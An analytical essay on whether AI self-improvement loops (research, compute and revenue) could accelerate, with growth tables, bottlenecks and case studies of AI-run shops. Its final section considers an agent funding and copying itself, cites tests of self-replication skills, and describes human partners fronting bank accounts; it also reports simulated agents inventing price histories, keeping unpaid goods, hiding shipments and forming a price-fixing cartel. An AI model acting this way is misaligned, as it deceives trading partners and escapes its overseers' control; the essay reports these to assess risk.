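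The expression y(t + d) covers the loop in which better AI raises output, and that output pays for training compute and data. This loop could run even if algorithms never improved. The last expression, by(e + k)/(1 − φ), covers the loop in which output pays for research compute, which leads to better algorithms.

The condition assumes that compute and data accumulate at a rate proportional to output. That holds if companies invest a constant share of output and prices don't depend on how much they buy. If the elasticity of chip supply is 4, one percent more spending buys only 0.8 percent more compute, and every loop that runs through compute purchases is a fifth weaker. The condition also assumes that φ and y(t + d) are each below one.

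Several loops can be strong enough together to accelerate growth even if each is too weak alone. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.40, the loop through training compute and data 0.40, and the loop through research compute 0.16. The total is 0.96, which is below 1, so growth slows. If capability then starts to raise output by a quarter more than before, the two loops through compute, which both depend on money, rise to 0.50 and 0.20. The total becomes 1.10, so growth accelerates.

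### The money loop

For AI companies, revenue has tended to grow tenfold per 15 ECI points, which makes y about 0.154, and t is about 6.5. Their product is 1.0, which would put this loop at the threshold without any help from AI research. This calculation is weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues don't make it.

The product is near one mainly because revenue and training compute have grown at similar rates. Revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures is 0.96, and that calculation doesn't include capability. Algorithms also improved and more firms adopted AI over the same years, so compute explains only part of the revenue growth. With the lower slopes of the Llama families, the product falls to between 0.5 and 0.7.

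Cunningham and colleagues suggest that y could describe a company's whole budget, including money from investors, instead of only its revenue. If investors put in more money because the models got better, their money is part of the loop and strengthens it. If they would have invested anyway, their money is an outside input, and the growth it pays for doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself. Company accounts don't distinguish between the two cases.

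For the economy as a whole, the loop is still very weak. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. If the best ECI score keeps rising by 14 points a year, their forecast implies an elasticity of about 0.0002. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.001. Their forecast may be far too low. AI companies can also grow for years by taking a larger share of existing spending, though this growth has a limit.

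### The research loop

Cunningham and colleagues test only the research loop against data. They rewrite its condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines researchers, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. If the effect of algorithms is 6.5, acceleration requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

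The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The comparison of 9 with 15 percent can easily come out the other way. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold, for everything that goes into a model:

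| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At 10-fold, the loop would already be accelerating.

The 9 percent is just as uncertain. The fourfold gain is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The gain is also in people's productivity, but research needs compute too. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

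But 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 points corresponds to a 19 percent gain. Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers suggests such a rise. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

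A different method from the same paper makes the threshold look further away. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the effect of capability on research effort equals γ × S, where S is the share of the budget spent on running AI models and γ measures how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Older data put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running models to reach 15 percent per point. Companies don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

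### If AI did all the research

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, assume that AI has already replaced human researchers. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. They call this return r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than one.

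Past estimates of r for software are scattered around one. They include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and about 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also consider two loops in hardware, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. They give rough odds that each would accelerate:

| Loop | Chance of acceleration |
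|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip design | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip design together | 75% |
| All three together | 90% |

The odds for chip design depend on a series of adjustments to r. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with an r of about 5 for all chip research and reduce it to 3 because people's thinking is perhaps 60 percent of the input. They double that to 6 because more computing power also allows more capable models, then cut it to 4 because easy gains run out. Each adjustment is a judgment, but r would still exceed one if the final estimate were three times too high.

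These odds of acceleration assume that full automation has already happened and that no regulation or other human obstacle gets in the way. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at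 which the equations give infinite growth.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the step most in doubt, so its six years are not a forecast of when this will happen. It is more useful for showing how little automation the other sectors need. Even if software research is slightly too weak on its own, it can accelerate once some of the gains from chip design and other fields feed back into it.

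Companies can reinforce one another in a similar way. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), sharing improvements across organisations can make the research community accelerate even if no single organisation would on its own. An estimate for one company, like the one based on Anthropic's survey, could therefore miss part of the loop.

### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

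A model with a single r treats the quantity and quality of research as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year students could replace the best AI researcher. Tadepalli (2026) rejects that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

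Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but the pace is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without providing more AI labour in total.

How much the remaining human tasks hold research back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can be at most

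(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as productive as with people alone. The formula assumes that researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0.61 | Limit if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9× | 2.5× |
| 75% | 35× | 6.3× |
| 90% | 370× | 22× |

Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from a model of the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues found 0.25 between stages of software development, which may be closer to AI research.

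Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates to get growth of 2.5-fold a year and compares it with 2.4-fold growth in research staff. The return is the ratio of their logarithms, 1.07. For capability, he estimates from METR's time horizons that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still have to do. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45. With a σ of 0.25, it would be 1.8.

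Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only capability grew fast enough. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more robust, since it held in 80 percent of the draws. But the efficiency figure itself is unreliable. The return would be 1.36 if based only on the fall in inference prices that remains after subtracting hardware gains, and 0.10 if based only on algorithmic gains that work at any scale. The price-based estimate measures the right thing, the cost of running a model, but because it is a residual, it may include more than algorithmic gains.

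The doubts about time horizons also apply to Tadepalli's capability estimate. If models can do long tasks only when a program can check the answer, they have automated less research than the horizon suggests. The return of 3.45 is high enough to tolerate a large error of this kind, which is one reason to worry more about efficiency.

### What could weaken the loop

Both calibrations already include diminishing returns, because algorithmic efficiency grew in the past while ideas were getting harder to find. It is unclear whether AI runs out of ideas sooner than people do. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent speed-up, and their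 returns fell much more slowly.

That result comes from a single run, and a better model might find ideas that this one missed. But if every new model quickly ran out of ideas, the loop would depend on how many more the next model could find, and running more copies of the same model would add little.

Experimental compute is probably the most serious bottleneck. A hundred times as many automated researchers can't run a hundred times as many experiments on the same chips. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his 49 percent could be much too high. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate that allows for this bottleneck and puts r for software between 0.5 and 2, so the loop may or may not be strong enough to accelerate by itself.

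Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their benefits, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones. If so, research on fixed compute would yield less and less. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because growing compute led them to look for methods that suit large runs. A laboratory whose supply of chips was fixed would have reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as academic groups already do. No large laboratory has had to try this, so there is little evidence on how well it would work.

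Researchers have a similar dispute about data. Some think that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers can gain from filtering web text only once, but AI could help build new training problems for reinforcement learning, and the supply of those problems may be easier to expand.

AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose a training run needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 to 55, and no improvement can cut it below 50. The loop looks strong at first and then fades, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Someone who measured the loop's strength during the spurt would wrongly conclude that it could keep accelerating.

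Even a lasting acceleration could remain narrow. AI might keep getting better at optimising code and passing benchmarks but make little progress on work whose results are hard to check. Customers who need such work would not pay much more for the AI, so the research loop would speed up while the money loop gained little. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but say it could spread, for example if a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered how models can learn new skills from very few examples.

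## Which link in the loop is slowest?

Building data centres and filling them with chips is the slowest step in the money loop. It takes about 12 to 18 months, while the full loop takes two to four years. World chip supply also grows more slowly than the leading laboratories' spending, so the laboratories can keep up their present pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

### Strength and speed

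A loop's strength determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but two loops of equal strength can run at very different speeds. Suppose the compute a company adds today depends on how much it had τ years ago, because it takes that long to turn better models into money and money into working chips:

speed of growth now = k × level τ years ago.

This loop has a strength of exactly one whatever the delay, so growth settles at a steady rate g, which satisfies g × e^(gτ) = k. If k is 1.39, compute quadruples every year when there is no delay. Longer delays give:

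| Delay | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0× |
| 1 year | 2.0× |
| 2 years | 1.7× |
| 4 years | 1.4× |

One full turn of the loop takes as long as financing, building, training, release and adoption combined. For financing and building, Anthropic's infrastructure plan provides some dates. Anthropic announced the $50 billion plan in November 2025 and arranged much of the debt in early 2026. Installation of the first Google-designed servers was under way by August 2026, and Epoch AI reports that lenders should have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for the servers by summer 2027. The table continues the timeline until the new compute earns money.

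| Stage | Months | Anthropic's plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | 2–5 | To early 2026 | Dated debt deals |
| Building and delivery | 12–18 | To summer 2027 | Anthropic's ordering times, payment schedule |
| Training | 3–6 | To late 2027 | GPT-4.5's estimated 90 to 165 days |
| Release | 1–6 | To early 2028 | Assumption |
| Adoption | 3–12 | To late 2028 | Judgment from revenue data |
| Total | 21–47 | | |

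Everything after summer 2027 is a projection. The release row is a guess because laboratories rarely say when they finished training a model. Adoption is hard to date because it has no clear end. OpenAI's sales rose within weeks of GPT-6's launch, but companies can take months to approve new software and then keep raising their spending for a year or more.

The building stage can be shortened somewhat. CoreWeave needed about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But installation is a small part of the 12 to 18 months.

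This loop is too slow to have produced the growth of the past few years by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend about $90 billion a year on compute, more than 40 times their combined revenue run rate at the start of 2024. Investors supplied much of the difference because they expected revenue to grow. With that money, the companies can buy compute before they earn the revenue to fund it, but they still have to wait for buildings and chips. When Anthropic's sales jumped in early 2026, most of the new capacity it could order in response would not arrive until 2027.

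A laboratory can shorten a turn of the loop in two ways. If customers are already waiting, it can skip training a new model, because new chips can earn money on the day they start running an existing one. It can also take over chips that somebody else has installed. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 from Musk's company. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

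The research loop can run much faster than the money loop because it needs no new buildings. A laboratory can use a model in its own research as soon as training ends, so one cycle might take less than a year. Cunningham and colleagues focus their calibration on the research loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Which quantities grow fastest?

The table compares the growth rates. The chip supply figures come from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and an older Epoch AI series on total capacity. The figures for the largest sites come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and a companion Epoch AI dataset.

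| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.7×, then 7.5× | 2025, then 2026 to August |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | Estimate of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Estimate of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
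| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7× | Trend as of mid-2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3–1.5× | Long-run rate, then 2023 to 2025 |

Anthropic's accounts support the fourfold figure. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 329 percent higher than a year earlier, or 4.3 times as much.

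The growth in chip sales is roughly consistent with the last two rows of spending and price. If buyers spend 1.7 times as much each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much performance, sales of computing power grow 2.55-fold a year. Somewhat more than half of that growth comes from higher spending, so growth would slow considerably if capex stopped rising.

Total capacity has grown faster than quarterly sales because the average since 2022 includes an exceptional year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in total capacity will settle at the same rate. It had already slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year of data. 2.5-fold is therefore a better guide to the next few years than 3.3-fold.

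It could also turn out too low. The last quarter in Epoch AI's data ended in July 2026, when Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin generation. Nvidia took in about $20 billion from Rubin the following quarter. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

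Capex is an imperfect predictor of how much compute arrives in the same year. Axios points out that some of the money goes to data-centre leases and power contracts that will only be useful later.

The largest sites are growing faster than they used to. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold. Their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and their power needs doubled. Their recent 3.3-fold growth means a laboratory can expand compute at one site faster than the world can expand its total.

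### Growing by taking a larger share

A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply as long as other users have chips to give up. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI has since estimated how much computing power the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025, on both owned and rented chips. The last column assumes that the chips operating worldwide had the combined computing power of 16 million H100s.

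| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | 38% |

The shares depend on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. Sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. With 12 million running, the five developers' share rises to 51 percent. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute and that the five together probably used less than half.

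The rest runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models and systems unrelated to chatbots. Meta uses large numbers of chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and credits these recommendations with much of a 30 percent rise in time spent watching Instagram videos. Owners of such systems won't give up their chips cheaply, and much of the remaining capacity is committed under long contracts.

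The growth rates also show how long this room for expansion can last. If a group holds a given share of world compute and outgrows the total, it would reach 100 percent after

ln(1/share) / ln(group's growth ÷ world growth)

years. The next table assumes a starting share of 40 percent at the end of 2025, close to the 38 percent above.

| Group's growth per year | World grows 2.5× | World grows 3.3× |
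|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 5.0 years | Never |

At fourfold growth, the group would therefore reach the ceiling around the end of 2027 or in late 2030. The limit would start to constrain it well before then. Suppose the group uses 40 of the world's 100 units of compute, and world supply grows 2.5-fold a year. After a year the group has 160 of 250 units, and everybody else has gone from 60 to 90. In the second year the group would need 640 units, but the world would have only 625.

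The two-year figure is probably too short because the five developers don't all grow fourfold a year. OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold, and there is no published growth estimate for the whole group. Their orders also encourage chip makers to produce more, which raises the ceiling. Epoch AI's illustration uses only the top two companies. If they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

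### The limit set by the economy

Once the laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as world chip production. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need total capex to rise 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year, after allowing for better chips. AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output. The table assumes that AI capex is 1 percent of world output in 2027 and ignores ordinary economic growth.

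| Year | Share of world output if capex grows 1.7× | If capex grows 2.7× |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% |
| 2029 | 3% | 7% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |

Even the present 70 percent growth rate can't last far into the 2030s. Spending on compute can outgrow the economy only while its share of the economy rises, and that share must stop rising before it reaches 100 percent. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3 percent a year and chips keep improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, sales of computing power grow by roughly 35 to 55 percent a year. The stock of computing power would still grow for years as chip makers added to it, and laboratories could keep training new models.

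The growth rate of training compute would have a large effect on capability if ten times the compute adds 15 ECI points. Fourfold annual growth would add 9 points a year, 2.5-fold growth would add 6, and 1.4-fold growth about 2. With the lower slopes of the Llama families, all three gains would be roughly a quarter to a half smaller.

Better algorithms come on top of these gains, unless they also depend on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. They predict METR's time horizon with

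future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, it halves, and a horizon that used to double every four months would double every eight. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the ratio from the models of OpenAI, the company with the most data, and take future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030. On those forecasts, compute stays close to its 2018–2025 trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The slowdown delays the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon, because models reach any given task length later at the higher success rate, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

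The formula implies that the horizon stops growing when compute stops growing. If researchers can still make progress by finding methods suited to a fixed supply of compute, the forecast is too pessimistic.

The other reply is that AI could make the economy itself grow faster, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model. You and Bye calculate that frontier AI revenue would match today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling. They call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows that either revenue growth slows by then or AI changes the whole economy.

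The evidence so far favours a slowdown. Capex can grow 70 percent a year and stay a constant share of output only if the world economy grows that fast too. Even if AI adds ten times as much to output as the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect, the economy will grow far more slowly.

### Which limit binds when?

At the end of 2026, the supply of working chips is probably still the main limit on the leading laboratories. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", Tom's Hardware reports, and it paid well above its usual prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter. It had plenty of cash. Among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates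 that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

The case has weakened since spring. Rents fell in November, partly because of new export rules, and OpenAI's revenue stalled, reportedly because of a weak model. A company in that position needs a better product more than it needs more chips to serve customers.

In two to three years, the most likely limit is total chip production, because the labs will have taken over much of the compute that others use today. Chip production will be the limit only if the labs' revenue keeps growing fast. Anthropic has to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year to pay for what it has ordered, and Understanding AI warns that demand for Claude Code and its other products may be close to saturation. If so, lenders would soon notice that revenue had become the limit while chips were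 still arriving.

Chip rents should show whether production or revenue is the limit. If production is the limit, rents stay high and old chips remain in use. If revenue is the limit, rents fall and laboratories try to get out of their contracts.

If nothing else stops the growth first, the size of the economy will limit it in the 2030s. How fast the money loop can run will then depend on how much AI adds to total output. Adoption outside the AI industry will be the slowest link, because companies have to reorganise their work around AI before it can raise output by much.

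## Could an AI system run the loop on its own account?

An AI agent could keep itself running without a company behind it only if its work earned more than its compute cost. In two shops that agents ran with real money in 2026, the bill for the AI model was often as large as the shop's sales, before counting rent, wages and stock. Agents have made steady profits in simulations, but even those profits would not pay for a server with eight H100s.

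### The agent's budget

Eight H100s cost about $13,500 a month on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour per GPU, usually with about $41,000 due in advance. At Nebius' on-demand rate of $4.50, the same eight cost $25,900 a month.

An agent can also buy the work through an API, like any other customer. Suppose it does one coding task an hour around the clock, or 720 a month:

| Route | Cost per task | Cost per month |
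|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cached | $0.10 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cached | $3.36 | $2,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | $7.09 | $5,100 |
| Eight H100s, one-year contract | – | $13,500 |
| Eight H100s, on demand | – | $25,900 |

The first two rows are for the bug repair in the earlier comparison of API prices. The third row uses the average cost that Artificial Analysis (2026) measured on its own coding tests, so the tasks are not quite the same.

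A single agent is therefore far cheaper to run through an API. With DeepSeek's model, the server would have to do the work of about 190 such agents to cost less than the API. The server's advantage is that no model provider can cut the agent off, but in practice the server can run only open-weight models.

At the Remote Labor Index's average freelance fee of $633 a project, the agent would need about 21 accepted projects a month to pay for the server. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent of the index's projects, so at that rate it would have to attempt about 135 a month, and clients would reject about 114 of them. Fable 5 is also a closed model, so the agent couldn't run it on the server, and the open-weight models it could run would probably do worse.

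### Shops with real money

In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when running businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

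Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that it priced below what it had paid for them.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for its stock. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Claudius had largely eliminated loss-making weeks by December 2025. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, may have made things worse. It was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, but it approved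 requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

These profits don't show that the agents could have supported themselves. People still approved purchases, delivered goods and stepped in when the agents got into trouble with customers. Anthropic doesn't report the total profit or the cost of running the models. The chief-executive agent's revenue target for one quarter was $15,000. Even if the shop had met it, that would have covered little more than a third of the rent for eight H100s for those three months.

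The shop did far worse with hostile customers. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters also talked it into giving away its entire stock. An agent with its own money would have to expect such customers all the time.

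Andon Labs has since placed vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's was still running in spring 2026, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, although its staff regularly intervened.

Its largest experiment is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, orders the goods, sets prices and plans the employees' shifts. After five months, Luna had a little over $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

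The AI model alone cost about $20,000, which Andon Labs paid to Anthropic. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited the shop and thought its finances were worse, with revenue far below the cost of tokens. By either account, Luna does not pay for its own computing.

The true loss must be larger than $40,000. Luna's budget could have covered at most $60,000 of costs, even if all the sales revenue went back into it. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the model cost another $20,000. That would leave $2,500 for two full-time employees, the stock and the decoration, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills separately.

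At the same sales, the shop still couldn't pay its rent with a cheaper model. On benchmarks, the price of a given level of ability has fallen 5- to 13-fold in a year. If the price of Luna's level of ability fell that much, five months of AI use would cost between $1,500 and $4,000 instead of $20,000. An online business without premises or staff would gain much more from cheaper models.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas, has had similar trouble. In May 2026, about a month after opening, it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so it was too early to judge the business. By November, those costs no longer explained its poor results. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm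 café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of them the token bill matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

### Simulated profits

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with late deliveries and dishonest sellers. The first column of figures below comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except the last row, which is Andon Labs' estimate as given in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

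| Model | Balance after one year | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $1,160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $890 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $840 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $730 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | $5,200 |

Astra would need about eleven such businesses to pay for eight H100s, and the strong human strategy would need between two and three. Progress has been quick. Claude Opus 4.6 led an earlier ranking in 2026 with just over $8,000. The order of the models in the middle means little, because the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

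The cost of running the model also matters. A run takes 60 million to 100 million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary. At Opus 5.5's list price, that output would cost $1,200 to $2,000, not counting input tokens. Opus 5.5 gained $8,735 over the year.

The simulation also leaves out much of what ruined the real shops. The agent pays $2 a day in fees instead of $7,500 a month in rent, and it has no employees. It can also treat suppliers in ways that would bring lawsuits in a real business. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. In an earlier competition between agents, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models were more profitable in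 its tests. A real company that behaved this way would soon lose its suppliers, so it probably could not make some of the simulated profit.

### Could it copy itself?

An agent that earned more than it cost to run could spend the surplus on more copies of itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested advanced models on the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy on it. In controlled settings, the models' success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

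The tests measure these skills separately, but an agent would need all of them in succession. If copying took five steps and each independently succeeded 60 percent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed 59 percent of the time, so moderate progress could make a large difference. But an average of 60 percent could also include one step that models almost never complete, in which case the whole sequence would almost always fail.

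Controlled tests also can't show how banks, cloud companies and security teams would respond over weeks or months, and they don't show whether the copy could pay its bills. Each additional server costs $13,500 a month, and a copy without an income will lose the server unless somebody else pays for it, knowingly or not.

Copies that sell the same thing also take customers from one another. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran vending machines at the same location in the simulation, their combined balance was 22 percent lower than when each ran alone. Copies of a single model might compete less than these three different models did, or form a cartel, as Opus 4.6 did. Still, an agent can't assume that later copies will be profitable just because the first one was.

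### Who can hold the money?

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't hold a bank account, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. Banks have to check who their customers are, and landlords and cloud companies want someone they can sue over unpaid bills.

At Andon Market, people filled these gaps. The founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

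It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults its human board when it gets stuck. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. The clerk has less reason to exaggerate the agent's independence, but he sees only the work done in the shop.

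An AI agent can get access to money more easily than it can own it. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking. Y Combinator's *Naïve*, a start-up's description of its own product, advertises AI employees with their own identity and bank account. A person or company presumably still legally owns such an account and can close it. But a human partner can lend their name, take a share of the earnings and leave every decision to the agent. That partner has a reason to keep the agent running as long as it makes money.

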